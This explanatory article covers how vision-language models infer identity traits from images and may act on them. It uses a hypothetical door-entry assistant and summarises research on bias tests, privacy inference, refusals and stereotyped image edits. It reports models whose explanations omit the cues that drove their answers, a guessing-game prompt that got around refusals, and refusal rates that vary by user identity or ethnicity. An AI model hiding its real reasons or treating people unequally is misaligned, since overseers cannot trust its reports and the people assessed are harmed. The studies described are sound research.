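# Vision-language models acting on identity inferred from appearance

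## What does it mean for a model to act on inferred identity?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption, an answer or a command that other software carries out. Pictures of people contain cues to the groups those people may belong to, such as skin tone, a headscarf, a wheelchair or a rainbow flag on the wall behind them. These cues can change a VLM's output even when the task has nothing to do with identity. The concern is greatest for protected characteristics, which are traits such as race, religion, disability, sex and sexual orientation for which the law or a policy restricts unequal treatment.

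Suppose an office building has an AI assistant at its entrance, and a camera sends it a picture of whoever comes to the door. The building's manager has given it one written instruction, to let in people who have business there and help them find their way. The assistant can only open the door, ask for identification, offer a step-free route or call security. The instruction doesn't mention religion, race or disability.

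A similar assistant is already on sale. According to Amazon, Alexa+ Greetings, an assistant for Ring video doorbells, judges who is at the door from what they are wearing, holding or doing, and then talks to them. Ring says it asks visitors who they are and follows the owner's instructions. Amazon keeps these conversations separate from the smart home controls, whereas the imaginary assistant can also control the door.

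### From picture to action

The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides the work of a VLM into three steps: encode, reason and decode. In the first step, a vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The encoder then combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch of cloth can also reflect the head beneath it.

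The language model inside a VLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it represents each token as a vector too. A connector translates between the two kinds of vector. It can be as simple as a shallow neural network, as Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, explain. The language model then receives a single sequence,

$$[p_1, \dots, p_m, e_1, \dots, e_n],$$

in which each $p$ is an image token from the connector and each $e$ is a token of text. From there it writes its output one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image and all the text so far, and picks one.

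To find out what image tokens contain, Krojer and colleagues compared them with the vectors that language models form for words in about three million captions. Averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers they examined, 68% of image tokens had a close match that made sense for that part of the picture. For example, a patch of a tall building was close to the word "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories. If the same holds for clothing, the language model would receive a headscarf in a form close to the word "headscarf", which would link it to what the model learned from text about people who wear one.

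A token can draw only on the tokens before it, and in most current VLMs the image comes before the question. As Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused*, the image tokens therefore hold only what the image supplies. An instruction placed before the image could still influence them, but a question placed after it, such as "Is this visitor carrying a parcel?", cannot keep information about the scarf out of them.

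A VLM becomes an agent when a developer sets it up to take steps towards a goal by calling tools, operating software or moving a robot. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which the developer lists the available tools, the model writes a structured request naming one of them, and separate code carries out the request. The result goes back to the model, which may then make another request. At the entrance, the request might name the tool for opening doors and specify the left-hand door. The model predicts the text of this request just as it predicts the text of a caption, so a cue that can change a caption's wording can in principle change the choice of tool.

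Robots use a wider range of methods. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes some models that write movements as tokens and others that pass visual and language features to a separate decoder, which produces continuous motion. When a decoder turns features directly into motion, there may be no written reasoning to inspect. General-purpose models can now control robots too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra commands a robot arm from camera images without any training for the task. It succeeded in 22.48% of attempts across 42 simulated tasks, compared with 19.34% for the best of the specially trained policies listed beside it in the survey.

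### Cue, perceived identity, judgement, action

Suppose a woman in a headscarf walks up to the entrance holding a visitor's pass. The scarf is the visual cue. From it, the model may infer a perceived identity, such as "Muslim", which is the group it takes her to belong to, whether or not that is correct. It may then form a judgement, for instance that she is unlikely to work in the building. Finally, it may take an action, such as asking her for identification when it would have opened the door to someone else.

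This chain can stop at any point. The model may encode the scarf only as blue cloth. Or it may recognise a religious headscarf, and name the religion if asked, but treat the wearer like everybody else. Veikherman and colleagues offer evidence that VLMs often encode information they do not use. They took questions about the colour, material or shape of objects that two models had answered wrongly, and trained a small classifier to look for the right answer in each model's internal representations. They estimate that the models had encoded the evidence but not used it in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. The study involved no judgements of people, but it gives reason not to infer discrimination from a model's internal representations alone, since a model could encode "Muslim" without treating the wearer any differently.

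A judgement can also shift without changing the action. Suppose the model gives "open the door" a probability of 0.95 when the woman's hair is uncovered and 0.80 when she wears the scarf. If the software always takes the most probable action, the door opens both times and the log shows no difference. If the software samples from the probabilities instead, the door fails to open at first on about 20 visits in 100 when she wears the scarf, compared with 5 when she doesn't. Actions may also be uneven while the model's text is even-handed, which *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) calls "masking". The paper tested for it in four models that made hiring, lending and medical triage decisions from written profiles, with names as the only cue to race and gender. Masking did not appear in the way the paper had predicted, so for now it remains a possibility that auditors should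 check.

A model can also act on appearance without inferring an identity. It may have learned to associate covered hair with extra checks without forming any representation of religion, and the visitor is still kept waiting at the door. Distinguishing this from a decision based on perceived identity requires looking inside the model or running a cleverly designed experiment. People who disagree about whether a model "discriminates" are often thinking of different cases.

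### Cases that are easy to confuse

It matters whose identity the model infers. A wheelchair user who photographs a station and asks for the best way in is the system's user, and she chose to send the picture and can correct a mistake. The visitor at the entrance is a third party. The manager wrote the assistant's instructions, and the visitor never agreed to be assessed and may not learn that she was. She is a user in a sense, because she can answer the assistant's questions, but she can't see or change its instructions.

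A model may also infer identity with or without being asked. In one part of the benchmark *VisBias* (2025), models are asked to look at a photograph and choose the person's religion from Islam, Christianity, Hinduism and Buddhism. A model can refuse that request. In a task from *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the model gets an occupation, a short biography and a portrait, and must recommend a salary. No one asks about race or gender, so the model has no such request to refuse, but the face could still influence the salary it recommends. The entrance assistant is in the same position with every visitor.

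Inferences about identity can be stated or unstated. An unstated inference affects the output without appearing in the answer or the written reasoning. A model can also mention a trait without saying that it influenced the answer. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) asked VLMs whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Blond hair is more common among the women in that collection, so a model that relies on gender will tend to do worse on blond men and on women who are not blond. Many of the models mentioned gender in their reasoning, but none gave it as a reason for the answer.

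A model can also mention a cue in its explanation and still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) added misleading marks to pictures of coloured shapes and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 scenes that it had got right without them. The model chose the wrong answer that the marks suggested in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation didn't mention the marks. When the researchers added a misleading written hint as well, the model gave 49 wrong answers. Only six of those explanations mentioned neither cue, but 35 mentioned only the written hint and just eight mentioned the marks. The test used shapes and not people, but the result matters for any plan to monitor the entrance assistant by reading its explanations, because its log could record what a visitor said and omit what she wore.

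Last, the inference may be correct or wrong. *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius et al., 2026) treats gender, ethnicity and body type as perceived attributes rather than objective facts about a person, and the entrance example shows why this is sensible. If the model takes a Sikh man in a turban for a Muslim and the assistant calls security, the guard questions him for just as long as if the guess had been right, and a correct guess would not have justified the questioning either. Some harms do come only from errors, as when the assistant sends a man with a sprained ankle on a long detour to a ramp he doesn't need. Others require a correct guess, as when the assistant infers that a visitor is gay and writes it in a log that his employer reads, exposing something he may have kept private. So a more accurate model would not necessarily be safer. Errors also complicate measurement, because an audit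 that sorts visitors by self-reported religion would file the Sikh man's treatment under "Sikh" and could miss that the model was reacting to him as a Muslim.

### The same visitor twice

The manager can test whether the scarf makes a difference by using a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that are the same except for one cue to identity. The manager takes a camera image of the woman with her hair uncovered and edits a copy so that she wears a headscarf, keeping the pass, the coat, the light and the written instruction the same. The manager then gives the assistant each version separately and compares what it does. This is better than comparing everyone who wore a headscarf last month with everyone who didn't, because the two groups may have come at different hours, for different reasons, with or without a pass.

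A single pair proves little, because many models vary from run to run even on identical input. Suppose the manager tests 400 pairs. In 24 of them the assistant opens the door to the uncovered woman and asks the covered one for identification, and in 8 it does the opposite. The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes with the cue, is 32 out of 400, or 8%. The disparity, meaning the measured difference between the groups before anyone judges whether it is unfair, is 16 out of 400, or 4 percentage points. If identical images also produce different decisions 6% of the time, the 8% looks unimpressive against that noise floor. But random variation should push about as many decisions one way as the other. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired decisions, uses exactly this imbalance. With $a$ flips in one direction and $b$ in the other,

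$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b} = \frac{(24-8)^2}{32} = 8,$$

a value that chance alone would reach or exceed about once in 200 such experiments.

Real effects can be this size. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of comparison with text alone. They varied one sentence about religious affiliation in 2,500 loan applications and gave both versions to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, its reasoning treated a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a factor.

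Pairs of images are harder to make because in ordinary photographs race and gender go together with differences in clothing, background, pose and lighting, any of which could drive the result. Chen and colleagues therefore started from 48 real photographs and edited only the faces, producing ten combinations of race and gender from each. Kolli and colleagues generated 500 artificial faces and made about 50 variations of each, changing one feature at a time. A headscarf is less suited to this method because it is a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic without being one; some women wear a scarf against the cold or after chemotherapy. A wheelchair raises a different problem, since it gives the assistant a good reason to offer the step-free route but no reason to call security. The same pair of images can therefore reveal a considerate response in one action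 and an unjustified one in another, so the rules for acting on a cue and the measures of fairness have to be specific to the action.

### Which traits researchers have studied

Most of the evidence concerns race and gender. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems, most of them not specifically about VLMs. Gender featured in 79.9% of the papers, race or ethnicity in 30.2%, age in 20.6% and religion in 19.1%. According to Kolli and colleagues, controlled studies of images also focus more on race and gender. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes disability as "historically underrepresented in multimodal bias research".

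Religion, disability and sexual orientation are the least studied of these traits, though text-based work does cover them. The Bias Benchmark for QA, a widely used set of written questions, includes all three among its nine social dimensions, and *Melange* (2026) turns its scenarios into pictures, some of them about religion. Research methods are probably part of the reason for the imbalance. Researchers can edit a face to suggest another race or gender, and a name on a job application can suggest both, but neither method conveys much about disability. To suggest sexual orientation, researchers have to add something to the scene, such as a flag or a partner, and a model may react to a flag as a political symbol.

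## What can models tell about a person from a photograph, and when do they refuse to say?

A model that recognises one personal trait well in photographs may be poor at another, because the visible cues differ. Many of the cues to ethnicity are in the face. Religion shows mostly in clothing, and disability mostly in equipment. Sexual orientation may show in a partner, a symbol or a style of dress, or not at all.

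### Where the cues are

Skin tone, hair and facial features suggest ethnicity, as can dress or a name badge. Before releasing GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, OpenAI tested how well it recognised race, gender and age in public collections of faces, giving it five answers to choose from. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), its accuracy was similar across the three traits. Researchers still run such tests. *FaceLLM* (2025), for example, compares models on multiple-choice questions about race, using faces from the FairFace and UTKFace collections.

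Crowd workers assigned FairFace's race labels by looking at the pictures, so a high score means that a model agrees with those workers about what race people appear to be. Some of the people in the pictures would describe themselves differently.

The usual cues to religion are clothing or jewelry, such as a headscarf, turban, skullcap or cross, and sometimes surroundings, such as a shrine in the room. The face adds little except through ethnicity, which is a poor proxy, since an Arab person may well be Christian. The cues to disability are wheelchairs, white canes, hearing aids and guide dogs. Most religious people wear nothing that shows their religion, and epilepsy and chronic pain are usually invisible, so a model will miss many cases however well it processes the image. Cues to sexual orientation can also mislead, since two men with their arms around each other may be brothers.

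Published accuracy figures for religion, disability and sexual orientation are much scarcer than those for sex, age or location. One broad test, *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?* (Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues, 2026), showed 8,000 photographs to three small open models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, and asked about 67 private attributes, one at a time. Balanced accuracy was above 0.75 for most attributes and models. This measure averages the success rates on pictures with and without the attribute, so guessing scores 0.5.

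But the models only had to say whether a picture revealed a given attribute, not what it revealed. A model could pass by noticing that a photograph shows something about a man's religion, even if it would have named the wrong one. The models also reported attributes more often than the human annotators did. When Hrynenko and colleagues checked 50 such disagreements about gender, the models were right in only 18%, and they were often wrong because they had attributed a gender to a statue, a drawing or a doll. For age group they were right in 64%, so the human labels were unreliable too.

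### Pictures without the person

A photograph can reveal personal information about someone who has been cropped out of it. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) tested seven VLMs on pictures from Reddit, most of which did not show people. In one example from the paper, GPT-4V recognised a Green Bay Packers logo on the wall of a student's room and concluded that the occupant probably came from Wisconsin.

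Human annotators labelled each picture using web searches, and the researchers kept a label only if nothing in the poster's comments contradicted it. That left 554 labels for sex, age, income, education, occupation, marital status, place of residence and the place in the picture. The check was fairly weak, because a wrong guess about someone's income would be kept if the person never mentioned money. The best model matched 77.6% of the labels. Models that were more capable in general did better, which suggested that later ones would be more accurate still.

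When Tömekçe and colleagues asked plainly, some models refused to answer up to 54.5% of the questions. A prompt that turned the task into a guessing game got around the refusals. Letting a model zoom in on details raised its accuracy on precise location from 59.2% to 65.8%. The models were about 480 times as fast as the human annotators and 117 times cheaper. The researchers consider this a large part of the danger, since many people's privacy had depended on nobody making the effort to examine their photos.

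The eight attributes do not include ethnicity, religion, disability or sexual orientation. A model that can recognise a football logo could probably also recognise a prayer mat or a stairlift, but the 77.6% figure does not measure how often it would infer these other attributes correctly.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) extended this work to video in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*. They collected 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China and asked VLMs and 60 human participants to guess personal attributes from the videos. The models beat the humans on every attribute. However, they often cited common objects such as mobile phones as evidence, even though these objects made their guesses worse.

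Some models can also connect separate pieces of information about the same person. For *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) invented 40 people, gave each of them ten images and a written profile, and tested more than 50 models on tasks such as matching a face in one image to private details elsewhere. They found that 60% of widely used VLMs could do this kind of reasoning, with accuracy of up to 80%. If one image contains a visitor's face and another contains her face beside a medical letter, a model that links the two learns about her health even though the first image shows no sign of it. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) describes several studies in which combining images produced more detailed profiles than any single image.

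Accuracy still depends on the attribute. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on invented social media posts containing text and pictures. Google's Gemini scored 99.82 out of 100 for inferring sex, but all six models scored below 6 for income. A single score for "private attributes" can therefore obscure large differences between them.

### Reading sexual orientation from faces

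People claimed to read hidden traits from faces long before AI. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) traces these claims back to ancient physiognomy, the practice of judging character from appearance. It follows them to the nineteenth-century criminologist Cesare Lombroso, who claimed that criminals had recognisable features, and to the racial classifications of Nazi Germany.

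Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski made the best-known modern claim that sexual orientation can be inferred from a photograph in 2018. They trained a narrow classifier, not a VLM, on pictures from a dating site. Given pictures of one gay man and one straight man, it picked out the gay man in 81% of cases, compared with 61% for human judges. Some readers took the result as a sign that biology shapes both the face and sexual orientation.

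Critics replied that the classifier had probably learned how people present themselves. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov surveyed Americans and found that gay and straight people differed, on average, in whether they wore make-up, glasses or facial hair. Later research suggests that gay people may also choose more vibrant backgrounds for their profile pictures. People on a dating site are trying to attract a particular kind of partner, so their pictures may contain signals that a camera at an office entrance would not record.

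This is a strong criticism of the biological reading, but it does not remove the threat to privacy, which Wang and Kosinski had presented as a reason for publishing. A government that wants to find gay men could use a classifier whether it relies on the jaw or the haircut. The threat depends on how often the classifier is right in an ordinary population, and the 81% figure is a very misleading guide to that because half of the men in those comparisons were gay.

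Suppose that 5% of the people who pass a camera are gay. Suppose also that a classifier flags 80% of the gay people (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 80% of the straight people unflagged (its specificity). The share of flagged people who are gay is then

$$P(\text{gay} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.20 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.04}{0.23} \approx 0.17.$$

Out of 1,000 people, the classifier would flag 40 of the 50 who are gay and 190 of the 950 who are straight, so only about 17% of the people it flagged would be gay. Labeling everyone straight would give a higher overall accuracy, at 95%. For half of the flagged people to be gay, the share of straight people flagged would have to fall from 20% to about 4%.

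The same arithmetic applies to any uncommon trait, but the result depends on how common the trait is among the people present. At an event where half of the guests are gay, 80% of the same classifier's positive guesses would be right.

### How developers trained models to refuse

OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to identify people in pictures or to name sensitive traits such as their age and race. The company also trained it to refuse to make "ungrounded inferences", OpenAI's term for conclusions that neither the picture nor the text supports. Questions about which of two people is more dangerous, or what job a woman has, usually call for such inferences.

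The training data for ungrounded inferences came from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Reviewers checked the examples before OpenAI added them to the training set. If a prompt contained a photograph and asked for the person's personality type, the desired answer was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." After this training, GPT-4V refused every request for an ungrounded inference in OpenAI's internal tests and more than 98% of requests to identify people. Half of its refusals of ungrounded inferences were as concise as OpenAI wanted, up from 7.5% before the training.

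A model that refuses to name someone's race may still be able to recognise it. OpenAI measured GPT-4V's accuracy on race and then added refusals for most requests of that kind, reasoning that even a model equally accurate for every group could cause harm when used.

Refusing to describe faces kept useful information from blind users. Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind people and people with low vision, was testing GPT-4V as a way to describe photographs. Its testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of people's faces, including their own and their relatives', because sighted people get this information just by looking. OpenAI said it was designing a way for the service to describe faces without naming anyone. It left open whether models should infer gender, race or emotion from pictures, and whether blind users should have different rules.

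### Traits that models mention without being asked

Later models differ widely in what they refuse. The clearest comparison is in *Safe-LLaVA* (Kim, Swetha and colleagues, 2025), which introduces PRISM, a benchmark built from 2,200 images. PRISM covers age, gender, race, eye colour and body weight, but not religion, disability or sexual orientation.

PRISM has two parts. In the first, the model gets a direct question about one attribute, sometimes with an added instruction not to refuse. In the second, it gets an open-ended request, such as explaining the image in detail, and a judge checks whether the answer mentions any of the five attributes. The judges are AI models from the GPT and Gemini families. The table shows how often each model refused direct questions asked without the added instruction, and how often its open-ended answers mentioned at least one attribute. The figures for the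 open models are based on the GPT judge's verdicts, and those for GPT-4o and Gemini come from the supplement to *Safe-LLaVA*.

| Model | Direct questions refused | Open answers mentioning an attribute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 64% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 2% | 95% |
| InternVL3-8B | 63% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3% | 45% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, retrained on its original data | 10% | 94% |
| Safe-LLaVA-7B | 99% | 8% |

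GPT-4o refused every direct question but still mentioned an attribute in nearly two thirds of its descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B hardly ever refused but mentioned attributes in its descriptions less often, so comparing refusals alone would wrongly suggest that GPT-4o is the less likely of the two to mention them unprompted.

Most of these mentions are fairly mundane. Qwen mentioned gender in 29% of its open answers, age in 26%, and race in only 3%. An answer counts as a leak if it includes the phrase "a young woman", which a blind user might find helpful. Gemma-4B is more worrying because it mentioned race in about 27% of its answers.

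The refusal figures are also less reliable than they look. When the question was about body weight and the prompt told the model not to refuse, the GPT judge counted 29% of Qwen's answers as refusals and the Gemini judge counted 74%. Many of InternVL3's apparent refusals were statements that the answer was hard to determine from the image, so the model might answer if the picture were clearer. Other researchers have had limited means of checking the results. Only part of PRISM's image set was public when *PrivMark* (2026) built a follow-up benchmark, so half of the benchmark's 400 images had to come from elsewhere.

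Kim and colleagues trace the leakage to training data. The data used to train LLaVA, a widely used family of open models, contain more than 400,000 references to gender and 54,000 to age. A model that learns to describe pictures from such text will learn to mention gender and age too. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o replace answers to direct questions about the five attributes with refusals and make descriptions neutral, so that "A young Asian man is reading a book" became "A person is reading a book."

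Training on the rewritten text produced Safe-LLaVA (last row of the table), whose scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Telling existing models not to reveal biometric information worked much less well. With that instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused between 2% and 30% of direct questions, depending on the wording and the judge.

The rewriting changed only the text, so Safe-LLaVA still trained on images of young men and old women, like any other LLaVA model. Its neutral descriptions don't show whether it still distinguishes between them internally.

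### Refusing to guess, agreeing to draw

In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta and colleagues compared models' text answers about sexual orientation with the edits they make to pictures. They tested two commercial systems that produce both text and images, gemini-2.5-flash-image and gpt-image-1-mini, on 1,002 AI-generated faces drawn equally from three collections. They ran most of the tests between December 2025 and early January 2026.

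They first asked Gemini and GPT to guess sexual orientation from 150 of the faces. When shown one face and asked whether the person was gay or straight, both consistently refused, usually explaining that sexual orientation cannot be determined from appearance. When shown two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused 92% of the time and GPT 91%.

The researchers then asked the models to edit each face in eight ways, one for each combination of Hispanic, Black, White or Asian with gay or straight. In a pilot, the systems had sometimes added a partner or a rainbow pin, so the final prompt ruled out extra people, flags and symbols. Gemini carried out almost every request. GPT still refused between 17% and 30% of them after five attempts, depending on the collection, and it sometimes refused a request on one attempt and carried it out on another. It refused requests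 with the word "gay" more often than those with "straight". On a sample of 100 photographs of real people, Gemini refused 2.75% of requests and GPT refused 21.25%.

To find out whether the edits followed a pattern, the researchers trained classifiers to separate the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. Accuracy would be near 50% if the two sets were alike, and it was roughly that when the classifiers tried to separate two halves of the same set. Between the "gay" and "straight" sets, accuracy was 83% to 84% for Gemini's pictures and 87% to 88% for GPT's. It was still 85% when the researchers cropped the pictures to the face. Part of the difference was in expression, since accuracy fell to 72% when they kept only pictures with fairly neutral mouths. Hair mattered too, especially in faces that looked female, where it accounted for nearly half of what one classifier relied on.

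Some difference was expected because the prompts asked for one, but the same difference appeared across hundreds of faces, even without symbols. That consistency is evidence that the systems have a visual stereotype of gay people. It is no evidence that gay people look like that, and the figures of 83% to 88% don't measure how accurately the systems recognise anyone's orientation.

In the last step, which is the most relevant to unstated inference, the researchers gave the edited pictures back to Gemini and GPT without saying how they had been edited, and asked for a short sketch of the person as a character in a novel. The models wrote 28,472 sketches. Sketches of the "gay" pictures more often mentioned work in fashion, theatre and clothing, while sketches of the "straight" ones more often mentioned contact sports such as soccer. Pictures edited to look Asian often led to surnames such as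 Chen and Tanaka, and those edited to look Hispanic often led to Torres and Ramirez.

So systems that refused to say whether someone was gay wrote different descriptions when a picture contained the stereotyped cues. It is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary photographs. The editing may have exaggerated the cues, and a request for a fictional character invites invention, unlike a request to screen a visitor. The systems may also have responded to hair and smiles without inferring orientation.

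The researchers repeated the editing test with criminal records. Both systems carried out more than 97% of the requests, and classifiers separated the "criminal" from the "innocent" pictures with 71% to 87% accuracy. The prompt forbade mugshot backgrounds and police placards, which an earlier version had produced and which would have made the task trivial. With the earlier prompt, GPT refused 79.3% of requests for a Black person with a criminal record and 17.3% for a Black person without one. Qwen, an open model, refused no requests. Its "gay" and "straight" pictures were as easy to separate as those of the commercial systems, but its "criminal" and "innocent" ones were close to indistinguishable.

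### Refusals that vary with identity

Refusals can also depend on who is asking. In *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in GPT-4V by changing how the user described themselves. The cue to identity was a written sentence about the user, not anything in the picture. An earlier manuscript, *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models* (2024), gives the details.

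The researchers took 630 images, each with a single face, from YouTube and TikTok material about vaccination and climate change. They asked GPT-4V to classify each person as female or male. In twenty versions of the prompt, the user stated a race and said they were a woman, a man, transgender or non-binary. The images and the task stayed the same.

GPT-4V refused 56% of the time when the user was a White transgender person. The rate ranged from 32% to 46% for other transgender users and from 18% to 40% for non-binary users. It refused women and men of the same races far less often, so a transgender user would have received less help with a routine image-coding task. A more charitable explanation is that GPT-4V may have been predicting how such a user would answer, since the prompt stated "my response is" and then offered only two options, and a non-binary person might well reject both.

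The same manuscript shows that GPT-4V answered some questions about gender, despite OpenAI's rule on sensitive traits. In a separate test on 87 images, all of its "female" labels were correct, as were 97% of its "male" labels.

Refusal rates can also differ with the ethnicity of the person pictured. *VISTA* (2026) reports refusal rates for six VLMs on pictures of people from five ethnic groups. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Many of Qwen2-VL's refusals included a statement that one should not judge people by their appearance, yet its refusal rate varied with the ethnicity of the people pictured. Ethnicity may not be the cause, since the pictures could differ in other ways, but refusals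 can show disparities between groups just as other outputs can.

This limits what the manager of the imaginary office building can learn by questioning the entrance assistant. Suppose the manager shows it the woman in the headscarf, asks whether she is Muslim, and gets a refusal. Training of the kind OpenAI describes links such questions to a standard reply, but it does not require the model to discard the information about the scarf. The assistant could refuse to answer and still use the scarf when deciding whether to open the door, so the manager would still need the paired images to find out whether it does.

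## Do judgements change when only a person's face or style changes?

In ordinary photographs, race and gender correlate with clothing, background and lighting, a problem called confounding. If a VLM guesses higher salaries for the White men in a collection of workplace photographs, it may be reacting to their suits or offices rather than their faces.

Chen and colleagues roughly estimated the size of the problem by having Gemini 2.5 Pro guess salary brackets from two sets of pictures, the uncontrolled photographs of *VisBias* and an edited set in which only the faces differed. For each group, they measured the gap between the model's answers for that group and its answers for everyone. The gap was about 12 times as large in the uncontrolled photographs as in the edited set for Middle Eastern people, five times as large for Black people and two and a half times as large for men. The pattern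 was less regular for guesses about education, where the gap was larger in the edited set for three of the five racial groups. Confounding may therefore hide a difference as well as exaggerate one, although the two sets also show different people, which could explain some of the contrast.

Generating the pictures gives researchers more control. In *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to draw people of various identities doing various activities, and combined the images into more than 30 million pairs, such as a man and a woman who are both programming. They then asked three small open VLMs questions such as whom to hire as a cook. Both people in such a pair do the same thing, but each was drawn separately, so their clothes and surroundings may also differ. If the generator draws people from one country in poorer clothes, a VLM's reaction to the clothes will look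 like a reaction to nationality.

### Changing only the face

Chen and colleagues instead edited real photographs, eight for each of six occupations (CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer). They used Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro with a fixed instruction to make the person look like, for example, a Black woman, and to leave the background, pose, clothing, expression, age and lighting unchanged. They edited each photograph to show each combination of five races and two genders, producing a collection of 480 images called FOCUS.

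The edits mostly changed the face. The average difference between paired images was more than six times as large inside the face as outside it, and GPT-4o recognised the intended race and gender in 97.9% of a sample of images. But the expression changed in 12.1% of the images, and because the bodies stayed the same, some images combine a woman's face with a man's build. Neither problem explains away the results. The pattern in judgements about safety hardly changed when the researchers kept only images with consistent expressions, and the gender gap in guessed salaries shrank by about an eighth when they kept only images in which face and body matched.

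The editor's own stereotypes are a more serious worry. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked three open editing models to show 84 people of seven races in roles such as CEO, cleaner or wheelchair user. None of the instructions asked for a change of race or skin tone, but AI judges found lighter skin in 62% to 71% of the edited pictures, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. Human raters also found differences between racial groups but saw less lightening overall. Chen and colleagues used a different editor, so FOCUS may not have this fault. If it does, some of its Black faces are too light, and the test would probably understate reactions to dark skin.

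*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) tested whether editing models add beards and moustaches more successfully to men's faces than to women's, and found no clear trend.

Chen and colleagues made a more direct check by repeating the test on 12 of their photographs with a second image editor, an OpenAI model. GPT-5's salary guesses favoured the same gender with both editors in every occupation that allowed a comparison. For Gemini and Qwen, the favoured gender matched only half the time, as would be expected by chance. There were only two photographs per occupation, so noise probably explains much of the disagreement. Still, a small gap in a single occupation is weak evidence if it comes from only one editor.

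It is also unclear what counts as changing only race. The instruction allowed the editor to alter hairstyle and accessories where the new face would otherwise look implausible. This was sensible, but hair is partly a matter of style, and people judge race from skin, features and hair together, and often from dress as well. Changing fewer of these isolates the face better but may make the picture look unnatural, while changing more brings styling back into the comparison. Chen and colleagues therefore present their results as disparities under one editing procedure and don't claim to have isolated race from everything associated with it.

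### Richer men, safer women

REFLECT, the benchmark built on FOCUS, tests GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek-VL2 on a forced choice, a multiple-choice question and a salary recommendation.

In the forced choice, the model sees two versions of the same photograph. It must say which person probably has the higher income, which is better educated, or which it would feel more comfortable asking for directions in the street. Ten versions of each photograph make 45 pairs, or 2,160 pairs per question across all 48 photographs. The researchers showed each pair twice with the order swapped, and kept the comparison only if the model picked the same person both times. They then computed a win rate for each group $g$:

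$$\text{WinRate}(g)=\frac{\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\mathbb{1}[\text{group}(y_t)=g]}{\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\mathbb{1}[\text{group}(i_t)=g\ \text{or}\ \text{group}(j_t)=g]}.$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of comparisons kept, $i_t$ and $j_t$ are the two pictures, $y_t$ is the one the model chose, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula counts a pair of two men as a win for men whichever the model picks. Of the 35 pairs per photograph that include a man, 10 show two men, so a model with no preference would give men a win rate of 64%. The paper also reports results for pairs of a man and a woman of the same race, where a win rate of 50% means no preference.

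Models tended to pick men as the higher earners and women as the safer strangers. GPT-5 and Gemini favoured men on education, while Llama and Qwen were more mixed. Race and gender also had a combined effect. Black women lost nearly all their income comparisons against many of the other groups, and White men often won theirs. Because the direction of the bias depends on the question, a single score for "bias towards men" would not describe these models. For the assistant at the office entrance, the safety judgement is probably more relevant, and it puts men at a disadvantage.

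The researchers discarded 1,246 of the 6,480 comparisons (19.2%). In 87.3% of these, the model had refused to answer, and in the rest it had contradicted itself when the order changed. They discarded 35% of the comparisons for the safety question, 13% for income and 9% for education. The share of safety comparisons they kept also varied by race, by about 11%, so the safety results may not represent all the pairs.

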